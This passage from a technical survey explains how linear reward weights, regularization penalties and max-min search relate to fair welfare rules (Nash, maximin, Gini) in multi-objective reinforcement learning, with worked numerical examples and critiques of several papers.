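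If we merge two different policies by averaging their frequencies, the merged policy's rewards are exactly the average of the original rewards, but its penalty is lower than the average of the original penalties. Everyone therefore gets a higher regularized return from the merged policy than from a coin toss between the original two. So two policies can't tie for the best weighted sum, because merging them would beat both. Jiang and colleagues conclude that each weight vector has exactly one best policy, and that every Pareto optimal policy is best under some weights.

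When the task has only one state, as when a model picks one response to one prompt, the best policy has a simple formula:

π_w(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) × exp((w r_1(a) + (1 − w) r_2(a)) / β).

Suppose the reference policy uses the two earlier response styles, (9, 1) and (1, 9), equally often. Without a penalty, the model uses only the second style when w is below 1/2 and only the first when w is above it. With β = 4, a weight of 0.5 gives an even mixture, and a weight of 0.6 raises the first style's share to about 60%. With β = 0.05, a weight of 0.51 already raises that share to 96%, so a small change in w near 1/2 moves the model almost entirely to one style.

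Lu and colleagues get a similar effect by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the system for acting less predictably. When they trained a weight-conditioned network on the two-state task without the bonus, its estimated returns fluctuated around the corners of the front. A bonus of strength 0.1 removed most of the fluctuation, and 0.5 gave nearly perfect estimates. But on a simulated hopping robot, a bonus of 0.8 lowered final performance.

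The guarantee applies to regularized returns, which may not be what the deployer wants to distribute fairly. Suppose the model has a third style that scores 0 for both groups, and the reference policy uses each style a third of the time. With β = 4 and equal weights, the trained model still uses the third style about 12.5% of the time, and each group gets about 4.37. An even mixture of the other two styles would give each group 5, but no weights produce that mixture at this β.

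If the developer subtracts the penalty after applying the power mean rather than before, the optimum still maximizes a weighted sum minus the penalty, but the weights may not add up to 1. A dial whose weights always add up to 1 may then need a different β to reach that optimum.

### Policies that can't randomize

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, interpretability or accountability. Without randomization, the Pareto front can curve inward in places, and linear weights can't reach the policies there.

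The two-state task has such a dent at (10, 2.5). No other deterministic policy dominates this point, so it is on the deterministic front, but at every weight one of its neighbours has a higher weighted sum. The dent doesn't stop weights from reaching the Nash welfare and maximin optima among the deterministic policies. Both optima are at (6.5, 8), which has the highest weighted sum for any weight between 1/6 and 1/2. Without convexity the guarantee no longer holds, but weights may still reach the optimum a deployer wants.

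A dent in the set of returns can prevent linear weights from reaching the Nash optimum. Suppose the scheduler may not randomize between policies but has a fourth policy, D, which returns (1.4, 3.1). The product of D's returns is 4.34, compared with 4 for both A and B, so D maximizes Nash welfare. At a weight of 2/3 on Ana, D scores 1.97 while A and B both score 2. A scores higher than D at every lower weight, and B does at every higher weight, so no weights select D.

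Röpke and colleagues find deterministic fronts without weights by repeatedly running a solver that looks for a policy better than a chosen reference point on every objective. If the solver succeeds, they add the policy to the front and discard everything it dominates. If it fails, they rule out everything better than the reference point. The method gets within any chosen distance of the whole front, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

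Dents may be shallow in large tasks because neighbouring corners of the polytope usually differ in only one state's action, and changing the action in a rarely visited state barely affects a policy's returns. The deterministic policies on the front can then lie so close together that randomizing between them gains little.

Greedy decoding can make a language model deterministic after training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and greedy decoding always takes the most probable one instead of drawing at random. Suppose a model has learned to use the (9, 1) style 60% of the time and the (1, 9) style otherwise, and the first token determines the style. Sampling returns (5.8, 4.2) on average, while greedy decoding always uses the first style and returns (9, 1). A deterministic model can still serve both groups by using different styles for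 different prompts. However, if every prompt involves the same trade-off, a linear dial will switch the style for all of them at the same weight.

A short list of saved checkpoints (copies of a network from different training runs or stages) also leaves gaps in the set of attainable returns. The deployer doesn't need weights here, because they can measure each checkpoint's returns and apply the welfare function to them directly.

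### Networks that can't represent the mixture

The attainable returns may not form a convex set even if policies can randomize. Suppose a task has two steps, and the network can't distinguish them or remember its earlier action, so it goes left with the same probability q both times. Going left twice gives Ana 1, going right twice gives Ben 1, and any other sequence gives both 0. The expected returns for Ana and Ben are (q², (1 − q)²).

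For this network, Nash welfare and maximin are both highest at q = 1/2, where the returns are (0.25, 0.25). No weights lead to this choice, because the weighted sum is always highest at q = 0 or q = 1. Tossing a coin before each run to decide between always going left and always going right would return (0.5, 0.5). A network that could see its first move could do equally well by choosing that move at random and then repeating it. So could a network that received a random bit at the start of each run.

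Because neural-network losses aren't convex in the parameters, researchers often settle for a local condition. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) uses Pareto stationarity, which requires only that some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. In the two-step task, q = 1/2 meets this condition with equal weights. But the equally weighted sum is lowest there, at 0.25 compared with 0.5 at either end, so training on that sum moves q away from 1/2.

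Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice in multi-task learning, where developers train one network to do several tasks, usually by minimizing a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. Specialized optimizers instead treat the tasks as separate objectives, and most compute a gradient for each one. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that minimizing the unweighted sum of the losses, with standard regularization and stabilization techniques, matched or beat these more complicated methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022) reached a similar conclusion.

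Hu and colleagues (2023) disagree. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, they prove that weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front for linear networks. In their experiments on a real dataset, specialized optimizers found balanced solutions that weighted sums didn't. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* cites their work for the claim that weighted sums tend to favour a subset of tasks, especially when the network has too few parameters. This is a serious concern for a deployer who wants maximin or Nash welfare, because these rules favour balanced solutions.

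The two sides partly answer different questions. A weighted sum can match other methods on overall performance without reaching every trade-off. A large network may also do well on all the tasks at once, which leaves little to trade off. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts both findings and identifies the effort of finding good weights as the main open problem.

*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which trains a network to edit other networks, compares weighted sums with a search method that doesn't assume convexity. When the task was to reduce bias in predictions from census data, the two methods produced similar fronts, but weighted sums needed many more settings to cover their front. This suggests that the front had no large dents. However, the comparison used data the networks hadn't seen in training, where neither method guarantees an optimal result, so the evidence is weaker than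 it looks.

These results don't tell a developer whether a particular network is large enough for a particular task, so it is worth testing directly.

### Testing with a mixture of policies

A developer can train policies at several weight settings and measure everyone's average returns under each, then pick two of the policies and toss a coin between them at the start of each episode. The mixture's returns should be close to the average of the two policies' returns. If they aren't, episodes probably affect one another, as when jobs left unfinished one day delay the next day's work. The developer then has to rely on the returns measured under the mixture instead of this average.

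The developer then compares the mixture with the policies from every weight setting. The comparison has to use welfare or each person's returns, because a mixture's weighted sum can never be higher than that of the better of its two policies. For the scheduler, an even mixture of A and B has a Nash welfare of 2.12, while the best weight setting gives 2, so adjusting the weights misses the optimum. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is a dent in the set of attainable returns, a tie between policies that the weights skip over, or poor training.

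To check for a dent in the set of attainable returns, the developer needs a candidate policy, such as one trained directly on Nash welfare. If a mixture of other policies gives every user more than the candidate does, no choice of weights will produce the candidate, however good the training. For example, if D is the candidate, using A on 57% of days and B on the rest gives the two users (1.43, 3.14), which is better for both than the (1.4, 3.1) they get from D.

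The margin here is only about 0.03 jobs a day. If each user's daily total has a standard deviation of one job, the developer would need to simulate several thousand days per policy to be confident the difference is real. The mixture that scores best out of many will also tend to look better than it is, so the developer should confirm it on new episodes.

Checking mixtures of two policies isn't always enough when there are more than two people. Suppose three policies return (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and the candidate returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Any mixture of two policies leaves someone with nothing, but an equal mixture of all three gives everyone 1. With n people, the developer may have to mix as many as n policies, and a small linear program can find the best proportions. Even if no mixture beats the candidate, weights may still fail to reach it, because the developer may not have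 found the policies whose mixture would beat it.

In some settings a deployer can't use such a mixture even if it scores best. If welfare applies within each run, as in the taxi example, average returns can be good even though the outcome is bad every day. Röpke and colleagues warn that in safety-critical settings a stochastic policy can dominate a deterministic one on average and still lead to catastrophe, so each policy in the mixture has to be acceptable by itself. Legal or procedural constraints can also prevent mixing. A benefits office may have to treat identical applications identically, and a regulator may have approved only one policy.

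The test is still useful in these settings because it can show that adjusting the weights further won't help. If the scheduler isn't allowed to toss coins, D remains the best available policy under Nash welfare, and the developer has to find it by some method other than linear weights.

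## Computing the weights that support a chosen optimum

If the attainable set is convex and a developer already knows which return vector is best, a short formula gives weights that reach it. The formula uses only the exponent p and the returns at the optimum. Those returns depend on the task's trade-offs, so the weights do too.

### The formula

Let u = (u_1, ..., u_n) be the attainable return vector with the highest M_p, where p is finite and every return is positive. The supporting weights are

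w_i proportional to u_i^(p−1),

scaled to add up to 1.

To see why, take any other attainable vector J. Because the set is convex, it also contains the points on the line from u to J. Moving a small fraction t of the way changes person i's return by t(J_i − u_i). A small change in person i's return changes M_p in proportion to u_i^(p−1), so for small t the change in welfare is proportional to

t × the sum over i of u_i^(p−1) (J_i − u_i).

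This sum can't be positive, because u is already the optimum. J's weighted sum is therefore no larger than u's.

The weights are all equal under the average (p = 1), proportional to 1/u_i under Nash welfare, and proportional to 1/u_i² under the harmonic mean. The scheduler's best coin toss under Nash welfare returns (1.5, 3), so the formula gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which match the boundary line found earlier.

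Multiplying each person's return by the Nash weight, 1/u_i, expresses it as a share of what that person gets at the optimum. The formula therefore implies that no attainable policy gives people a positive average percentage gain over the optimum. Switching from the coin toss to A lowers Ana's return by 33% and raises Ben's by 33%, and switching to B does the reverse.

Kim, Lee and colleagues derive the same formula differently in *FairDICE*. They maximize a sum of concave functions U_i(k_i), where k_i is a separate variable constrained to equal person i's expected return. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier μ_i, the rate at which total welfare would rise if person i received a little extra return from outside. At the optimum, μ_i equals the slope of U_i at k_i. This slope is 1/k_i for the logarithm and k_i^(−α) for α-fairness, which is the formula above with p = 1 − α. They note that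 with logarithms the problem resembles the Eisenberg–Gale program, which economists use to compute market equilibria.

The formula can give the wrong weights if the attainable set isn't convex. In Lu and colleagues' two-state task, the best deterministic policy under Nash welfare returns (6.5, 8), and any weight on the first objective between 1/6 and 1/2 selects it. But the formula gives a weight of 0.55, which selects the policy that returns (12.5, 2) instead.

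The formula is more widely useful for confirming that a policy is optimal. If a policy has the largest weighted sum under the weights that the formula gives for its own returns, it has the highest M_p in the attainable set, even if the set isn't convex. This is because M_p is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at those returns, and the weights give the tangent's slope. No attainable vector has a larger weighted sum, so none has higher welfare.

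Maximin needs separate treatment. If one person is strictly worse off than everyone else at the optimum, all the weight goes to that person. Often, though, the optimum gives everyone the same return, and the slope of the front then determines the weights. Suppose that, along the front near this point, person 2 gains s units for each unit person 1 loses. Person 1's weight must then be s times person 2's, because otherwise a small step along the front would raise the weighted sum.

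### A curved front

Suppose the Pareto front for two people is the part of the curve

u_1² + (u_2/3)² = 1

where both returns are positive, and policies can also produce anything below it. Person 1 can get at most 1 and person 2 at most 3. At a point (u_1, u_2) on the curve, each unit that person 1 gives up lets person 2 gain 9u_1/u_2 units, so this is also the ratio of person 1's weight to person 2's. The formula requires the same ratio to equal (u_2/u_1)^(1−p). Setting the two equal gives u_2/u_1 = 9^(1/(2−p)), which locates the optimum for any p.

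| Rule | Best returns | Weight on person 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | (0.32, 2.85) | 0.50 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | (0.71, 2.12) | 0.75 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | (0.82, 1.71) | 0.81 |
| Maximin | (0.95, 0.95) | 0.90 |

Each of these weights selects only its own optimum, because a straight line can touch a curve like this at only one point. A deployer who knew the front could raise the weight from 0.50 to 0.90 and pass through the optimum of every power mean.

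Maximin treats both people identically and gives them the same return, even though the weight on person 1 is nine times the weight on person 2. Person 1's weight is high because, at the equal point, person 2 could gain nine units for each unit taken from person 1. With any smaller weight on person 1, making some of that exchange would increase the weighted sum.

The maximin result is also sensitive to small changes in the weight. Lowering the weight from 0.90 to 0.85 reduces the smaller return from 0.95 to 0.88. Raising it to 0.95 instead reduces the smaller return to 0.47, because person 2 then loses a lot for a tiny gain to person 1.

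### When the front changes

Now suppose person 2's tasks become harder and the front shrinks to u_1² + (u_2/2)² = 1, but the deployer leaves the weight at 0.90. The policy with the largest weighted sum now gives 0.98 to person 1 and only 0.43 to person 2. Maximin would give each of them 0.89, which requires a weight of 0.80. The table shows the effect of keeping the old weight under each rule.

| Rule | Old weight | Correct new weight | Welfare at old weight | Best welfare |
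|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Nash welfare | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Maximin | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.89 |

Only the average's weights stay the same, because their formula doesn't involve the returns. Nash welfare loses 4%, the harmonic mean 9% and maximin about half. Part of the difference arises because Nash welfare is smooth, so a small policy error near its optimum lowers it very little. The minimum has a sharp peak where the two returns are equal, so even a small error on either side lowers it noticeably.

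In this example, the new front is the old one with person 2's returns cut by a third. Rescaling one person's returns doesn't change the Nash ranking, so the same policy is still best, but the deployer has to lower the weight from 0.75 to 0.67 to keep it. Under maximin, both the weight and the policy have to change.

Weights that implement a welfare rule are therefore specific to one front, so a deployer can't treat "0.90 on person 1" as a general setting for maximin. Retraining the system, serving different users or receiving a different mix of requests can move the front. The weight setting stays the same when this happens, but the check described above can reveal the change. At a weight of 0.75 on the new front, the measured returns are (0.83, 1.11). For these returns, the formula gives a weight of 0.57, so 0.75 can no longer be right for Nash welfare.

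### A flat front

Kim, Lee and colleagues use a smaller example to argue that linear weights and fair welfare rules pose different problems. The system takes one action and stops. The first action gives two people (1, 4) and the second gives them (3, 1). If the system takes the first action with probability q, the expected returns are

(3 − 2q, 1 + 3q),

so the Pareto front is a straight line between the two actions.

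Maximin equalizes the returns at q = 0.4, where both people get 2.2. The Nash welfare product, (3 − 2q)(1 + 3q), is highest at q = 7/12, where the returns are about 1.83 and 2.75. The multipliers that Kim, Lee and colleagues calculate for Nash welfare are the reciprocals of these returns, about 0.5455 and 0.3636, which become 0.6 and 0.4 when scaled to add up to 1.

At these weights the first action scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and the second scores 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, so every mixture of the two also scores 2.2. The same weights support the maximin optimum, because the line has the same slope everywhere. They also support the optimum of every power mean with p below about 0.71, since each of these optima lies strictly between the two actions. For p from about 0.71 to 1, the optimum is the first action, and any weight on person 1 below 0.6 selects it.

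The maximin and Nash optima therefore both maximize the weighted sum, but so does every other mixture of the two actions. A solver given weights of 0.6 and 0.4 may return any of these mixtures, including the first action alone, which gives the worse-off person 1 instead of 2.2. Changing the weights slightly doesn't help, because the best policy is to always take the first action at 0.59 and to always take the second at 0.61.

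Kim, Lee and colleagues base their claim that linear scalarization can't capture fair goals on this example. The claim is right if the weights must single out the optimum, or if a procedure keeps only one policy per weight vector. But the weights can still reach the optimum, because it ties for the largest weighted sum.

Ties like this are common because the attainable set of a finite discounted task is a polytope. If the welfare optimum isn't at a corner, it lies inside a flat face, and any weights that make it optimal make the corners of that face equally good. Kim, Suh and colleagues show this in the two-step task from *AETDICE*. With equal weights, the mixture of two actions that maximizes the Nash welfare of expected returns ties with every other mixture of those actions.

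### Breaking ties with a penalty

A penalty for departing from a reference policy can break the ties. In *FairDICE*, the reference is a fixed dataset of past behaviour. Let d(s, a) be the learned policy's state-action frequencies and d_D(s, a) those in the dataset. Kim, Lee and colleagues define the penalty as β times

D = the sum over s and a of d_D(s, a) × f(d(s, a)/d_D(s, a)),

where f is strictly convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies.

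They compare two problems. The first maximizes welfare minus the penalty, U_1(J_1) + ... + U_n(J_n) − βD, where each U_i is strictly concave. The second maximizes μ_1 J_1 + ... + μ_n J_n − βD, with each μ_i fixed at the slope of U_i at the first problem's optimum. They state in Proposition 1 that both problems have the same unique optimal policy.

The welfare optimum also solves the linear problem with weights μ_i. Near that optimum, a small change in the frequencies has the same effect on U_i(J_i) as on μ_i J_i, because μ_i is the slope of U_i there. No small change improves the welfare objective, so none improves the linear objective either. The linear problem is concave, so a point that no small change can improve is its overall maximum. The solution is unique because, as in Jiang and colleagues' analysis, if two policies tied, merging them would give a policy better than both.

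The penalty also makes the frequencies unique. Without it, strict concavity guarantees only a unique best return vector, which several policies may produce. For example, two actions with identical rewards are tied under both Nash welfare and linear weights.

Kim, Lee and colleagues check the proposition on their flat example. They assume the dataset contains the first action 70% of the time and the second 30%, and set f(x) = (x − 1)²/2 and β = 1. If a policy takes the first action with probability q, the penalty simplifies to (q − 0.7)²/0.42. The policy that maximizes Nash welfare minus this penalty has q of about 0.661, between the unpenalized optimum of 0.583 and the dataset's 0.7. Its expected returns are about (1.68, 2.98), and their reciprocals give multipliers of 0.596 and 0.335.

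With these multipliers fixed, the weighted reward is about 1.94 for the first action and about 2.12 for the second, so the linear problem would always choose the second action if there were no penalty for moving away from the dataset. The marginal penalty exactly offsets this difference at q = 0.661, so the linear problem has the same solution as the welfare problem.

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in the replication study *[Re] FairDICE*, judged the derivation behind the method self-consistent apart from a probable misprint, a minus sign on the welfare term in one intermediate step. The final formula has the correct sign. When they implemented the misprinted version, the optimizer chose trivial weights and the algorithm merely imitated the dataset. They didn't try to verify the mathematics in detail, so their judgment adds only modest support, but the two-action example is simple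 enough to check by hand.

Proposition 1 assumes strictly concave functions, which excludes maximin. The result still holds for maximin, with some weights that add up to 1, because maximizing the minimum return is the same as maximizing the lowest weighted sum over all possible weights. In the flat example with β = 1, maximin minus the penalty still gives both people 2.2. The supporting weight on person 1 rises from 0.6 to about 0.89, and the equal outcome is the only optimum under that weight.

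As with the two response styles earlier, a weak penalty makes the dial very sensitive. In this example, the weight on person 1 that produces a given q is

w = 0.6 + β(0.7 − q)/1.05.

With β = 1, the unpenalized Nash optimum needs a weight of 0.711 and the maximin optimum needs 0.886. With β = 0.01, they need 0.6011 and 0.6029, and weights between about 0.597 and 0.607 cover the whole range of mixtures. Each weight still selects one policy, but a deployer would have to know the two actions' returns very precisely to choose the right weight. A larger β spreads the weights out, but it also pulls the policy more strongly towards the dataset when the developer optimizes welfare minus the penalty.

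### Weights that have to add up to 1

The multipliers in the numerical check add up to about 0.931, while most dials require weights that add up to 1. Without a penalty this doesn't matter, because dividing every weight by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. With a penalty it does. If S is the sum of the multipliers and w_i = μ_i/S, then

μ_1 J_1 + ... + μ_n J_n − βD = S × (w_1 J_1 + ... + w_n J_n − (β/S)D).

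A dial with weights w_i therefore needs a penalty strength of β/S to produce the same policy. In the example, the weights become 0.64 and 0.36, and the penalty strength rises from 1 to about 1.07. Leaving it at 1 would change q only slightly, from 0.661 to 0.658.

The error can be much larger if the returns are in different units. Suppose someone records all the rewards in units a tenth as large, so that the actions return (10, 40) and (30, 10). The sum of logarithms changes only by a constant, so the best policy under Nash welfare minus the penalty still has q = 0.661. The multipliers fall to a tenth of their previous values and add up to about 0.093. Scaled to add up to 1, they are still 0.64 and 0.36, but the dial now needs β to be about 10.7. If the developer leaves β at 1, the resulting policy takes the first action only 28% of the time. The expected returns are then about (24.4, 18.4)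 instead of (16.8, 29.8), and person 2 becomes worse off than person 1.

With only two actions, the deployer could compensate by setting the weight on person 1 to 0.604. With more actions, changing the weights alone may not be enough, because the penalty also affects how the policy divides its choices among actions that the weights rank differently.

Units matter less for the scaling if the developer subtracts the penalty from the power mean itself. S is then the rate at which M_p rises when everyone's return rises by the same small amount, and it stays the same if everyone's units change together. For the average and maximin, S is 1, so β doesn't need to change. For values of p in between, S is above 1 unless everyone has the same return. For example, S is about 1.15 at the Nash optimum on the original curved front. If the best policy under the penalized objective had those returns, a dial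 whose weights add up to 1 would need a β about 13% lower.

This problem does not arise when the developer subtracts the penalty from each person's return before applying the welfare function, as in Jiang and colleagues' analysis. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of J_i − βD equals the weighted sum of the returns minus βD, so the weighted objective needs the same β as the welfare rule. A developer who can choose where to put the penalty can therefore avoid the problem, but the welfare function then applies to penalized returns.

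### Gini welfare and the convex coverage set

A claim by Siddique and colleagues seems to solve the selection problem for generalized Gini welfare, another family of fair rules. Generalized Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the vector (1, 4) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and so does (4, 1). Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives maximin. The rule is concave, and it rises when anyone gains as long as every weight is positive, but for most weights it isn't a power mean.

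They state in Proposition 4.1 that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare. A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every linear weight vector. If the proposition held for every such set, a developer could collect one best policy for each weight vector and then pick the one with the highest Gini welfare.

The flat example shows that this doesn't work in general. The two actions (1, 4) and (3, 1) form a convex coverage set by themselves, because at least one of them is optimal for any given linear weights. With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, they score 1.6 and 1.4. The mixture that gives each person 2.2 scores higher, at 2.2, but it isn't in this set.

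The proposition does hold for a larger set. In the published paper, Siddique and colleagues include every policy that has the largest weighted sum under some weights, even if others tie with it. On the flat front, that set contains every mixture, including the one that returns (2.2, 2.2). The formula in a preprint of the paper has a strict inequality, which would rule out ties, but the accompanying text still reads "weakly preferred", so the strict sign is probably a misprint.

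Even with the larger set, Siddique and colleagues' proof has a gap. Gini welfare is the lowest weighted sum across all ways of assigning the Gini weights to people. With two people and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is the smaller of 0.8u_1 + 0.2u_2 and 0.2u_1 + 0.8u_2. In the proof, they fix one assignment and note that the coverage set contains a best policy for it. Because this is true for every assignment, they conclude that the set also contains a best policy for Gini welfare.

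In the flat example, the assignment with 0.8 on person 1 favours (3, 1), which scores 2.6, and the assignment with 0.8 on person 2 favours (1, 4), which scores 3.4. In both cases the larger weight is on the better-off person, whereas Gini welfare puts it on the worse-off person. Gini welfare is therefore the lowest of these weighted sums. The paper's formula correctly uses the minimum, although its text describes a maximum of linear functions. The argument would work if Gini welfare were the highest of the sums, but a policy that maximizes the lowest can be a compromise that is not the unique best policy under any assignment.

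When the attainable set is convex, the separation argument for concave welfare functions shows that some linear weights reach the Gini optimum, so a coverage set that includes all ties contains it. In the flat example, these weights are again 0.6 and 0.4, a weighted average of the two assignments (two-thirds of the one with 0.8 on person 1 and one-third of the other). If the larger Gini weight were below 0.6, no average of the two assignments would give 0.6 and 0.4. The optimum would then be (1, 4), and the two-action coverage set would be enough.

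Siddique and colleagues' discussion of randomization supports this reading. They illustrate a coverage set made of deterministic policies and note that mixing them can give fairer results than any one of them. In Proposition 4.3, they state that the best stochastic policy has Gini welfare at least as high as the best deterministic one, which is true because deterministic policies are a special case of stochastic ones. The improvement can be large, from 1.6 to 2.2 in the flat example.

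If policies can be mixed, a developer can therefore still use a small coverage set. It contains the policies needed to build the Gini optimum and the optimum for any power mean with p at most 1. The developer has to calculate the mixing probabilities from the policies' returns, because the linear weights don't determine them.

If mixing isn't possible, even the larger coverage set may leave out the fairest policy. Suppose the taxi must choose the same one of its three options, (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), every day. With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, these score 0.6, 1 and 0.4, so the balanced policy, (1, 1), is best. But no linear weights reach it, so no definition of the coverage set would include it. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on linear weights may miss parts of the Pareto front that curve inward.

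## Finding the weights when the optimum is not known

The formula for supporting weights requires the returns at the optimum, which a developer doesn't know until they have found it. The developer can try many weight settings and keep the best, or use the returns measured at one setting to choose the next. The second approach usually takes much less computation, and it can also show how far the current policy is from the optimum.

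### Searching a grid

In a grid search, the developer trains a policy for each of a set of evenly spaced weight vectors, measures everyone's returns and keeps the policy with the highest M_p. If the weights move in steps of 1/k, there are (k + n − 1)!/(k!(n − 1)!) weight vectors to try, one for each way to divide k steps among n people.

| People | Settings with steps of 0.1 | Settings with steps of 0.05 |
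|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 66 | 231 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10,626 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 10,015,005 |

Kim, Lee and colleagues needed 10 to 20 minutes to train one FairDICE policy on a simulated robot. At 15 minutes per policy, training one for each of the 1,001 weight settings for five people would take more than ten days. A network that takes the weights as an input has to be trained only once, but the developer still has to measure its returns at every setting.

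A finer grid of weights doesn't help where the Pareto front is flat. In the earlier example with actions that return (1, 4) and (3, 1), the developer can reach the maximin outcome, 2.2 for each person, only by mixing the policies that the grid search produced.

### Letting the returns choose the next weight

With two people, raising the weight on person 1 never lowers person 1's return under the best policy for that weight. A developer who wants the maximin policy can therefore try the middle of the weight range, see who is worse off, discard the half that gives that person less weight, and repeat. Ten steps locate the weight to within 0.001, which would take about a thousand settings on a grid.

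For Nash welfare and other power means with finite p, the developer can apply the supporting-weight formula to the measured returns. On the curved front from the last section, person 1 can get at most 1 and person 2 at most 3. At a weight of 0.50 on person 1, the best policy returns (0.32, 2.85). The Nash formula gives a weight of 0.90 for these returns. The weight that reaches the Nash optimum is 0.75, which lies between 0.50 and 0.90.

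If the developer moved all the way to the formula's weight each time, the weight would alternate between 0.50 and 0.90 forever, because at 0.90 the best policy returns (0.95, 0.95), for which the formula gives 0.50. Moving halfway each time works much better in this example, taking the weight from 0.50 to 0.70 and then to about 0.75.

### Maximin as a search over weights

With more people, the developer needs a quantity that shows whether a change to the weights is an improvement. For weights w that add up to 1, let L(w) be the largest weighted sum of returns over all attainable return vectors. Each weighted sum is an average of people's returns, so it's never below the smallest of them. L(w) is therefore at least the best attainable minimum for any choice of weights.

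If the attainable set is convex, the lowest of these upper limits is exact:

the maximum over J of min_i J_i = the minimum over w of L(w).

To see why, let m be the best attainable minimum. Under the weights from the separation argument, every vector that beats the maximin optimum has a weighted sum at least as large as that of any attainable vector. For every ε > 0, the vector that gives everyone m + ε beats the maximin optimum, and its weighted sum is m + ε. L at those weights is therefore at most m + ε for every ε > 0, so it is at most m.

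In the flat example, L(w) is the larger of 4 − 3w and 1 + 2w, where w is the weight on person 1. It is lowest at w = 0.6, where it equals 2.2, the maximin value. If the attainable set isn't convex, the lowest value of L is the best minimum that randomizing could achieve. For the taxi that must choose the same option every day, L never falls below 1.2, but the best minimum among its three options is 1.

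Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, derive the identity for reinforcement learning from linear programming. They also prove that L is convex and piecewise linear, so any local minimum a search finds is also a global minimum. The slope of L with respect to person i's weight is person i's return under the best policy for the current weights, so reducing L means shifting weight from people with high returns to people with low ones.

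### The same search for other power means

A similar identity holds for every p up to 1. For positive returns u, M_p(u) is the smallest value of

(1/n)(w_1 u_1 + ... + w_n u_n)

over all positive weights with M_q(w) at least 1, where q = p/(p − 1). This follows from the reverse Hölder inequality, which states that the average of w_i u_i is at least M_p(u) × M_q(w) when p is below 1. The two sides are equal when w_i is proportional to u_i^(p−1), which is the supporting-weight formula again. The cases p = 1, p = 0 and p = minus infinity are limits.

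| p | q | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | minus infinity | The smallest weight is at least 1 |
| 1/2 | −1 | Their harmonic mean is at least 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Their geometric mean is at least 1 |
| −1 | 1/2 | Their power mean with exponent 1/2 is at least 1 |
| minus infinity | 1 | Their average is at least 1 |

For example, the Nash welfare of (1, 4) is 2. Weights of (1, 1) give an average of 2.5, while weights of (2, 0.5), whose geometric mean is also 1, give 2. The exponent p determines how uneven the weights can usefully be. At p = 1, weights of 1 for everyone give the smallest average, while under maximin all the weight can go to one person.

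On a convex attainable set with positive returns, the highest M_p is therefore the minimum, over these weights, of the best weighted average. The weights that achieve this minimum support the welfare optimum. On the flat front, the Nash version gives a welfare of about 2.25 and weights of about (1.22, 0.82), or (0.6, 0.4) when scaled to sum to 1.

The identity also shows a developer when to stop searching. For dial weights that add up to 1, no attainable policy has a welfare above

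L(w)/(n × M_q(w)).

On the curved front, the policy at a weight of 0.70 has a Nash welfare of 1.206, and this limit is 1.244. So no other policy can improve Nash welfare by more than about 3%, and the developer may decide that this is close enough. The limit is valid only if training has found the best policy for the weighted sum. An undertrained policy makes L look too small, and the search may stop too early.

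### Why the weights settle while the policy keeps switching

Suppose a developer searches for the maximin policy on the flat front by changing person 1's weight a little after each round, in proportion to person 2's return minus person 1's. When the weight is below 0.6, the best policy returns (1, 4), so the weight rises by 3 small units. When it is above 0.6, the best policy returns (3, 1), so the weight falls by 2. The weight soon stays close to 0.6, but the policy keeps switching between the two actions, and whichever one the developer stops at gives someone a return of 1.

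The weight stays in place only if its rises and falls cancel out, so the search must use the first action in two rounds out of five. The returns averaged over all rounds are then (2.2, 2.2), the maximin optimum. The developer can therefore save the policies and pick one at random at the start of each run. This requires storing many policies. Averaging their parameters is not a substitute, because the resulting network needn't behave like a random choice among the policies.

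Another solution is to add a penalty or entropy bonus, so that each weight vector has a single best policy that changes smoothly with the weights. Park and colleagues illustrate this with three actions that return (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. L is lowest at equal weights, where the first two actions tie. A solver that picks only one of them gives one objective nothing, whereas the third action would give it 1. With an entropy bonus of strength 0.1, the best policy takes each of the first two actions 49.8% of the time, and each objective gets almost the maximin value of 1.5 per step. At strength 0.5, the policy takes the third action about 16% of the time, and both returns fall to about 1.42.

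### Max-min reinforcement learning

Park and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for systems that learn by trial and error, without a model of the task:

1. Start with equal weights. Train a network to estimate the future weighted reward of each action, including the entropy bonus. The policy chooses actions at random, with higher probabilities for higher estimates.
2. Make several copies of the network, give each one slightly different weights, and update each copy once on the same stored experience.
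3. Use each copy to estimate L at its own weights. Fit a linear regression to these estimates, whose coefficients approximate the slope of L.
4. Move the weights a small step down the slope, adjust them so that they are non-negative and add up to 1, and continue training the main network with the new weights. Then repeat from step 2.

In principle, the slope is the current policy's return vector, so a developer who tracks each person's return separately could skip the copies, but Park and colleagues' network estimates only the weighted total. They prove that, with enough copies, the regression finds the slope of a slightly smoothed version of the function. The proof assumes exact values of L, but each copy gets only one update. In their experiments, about 20 copies were enough.

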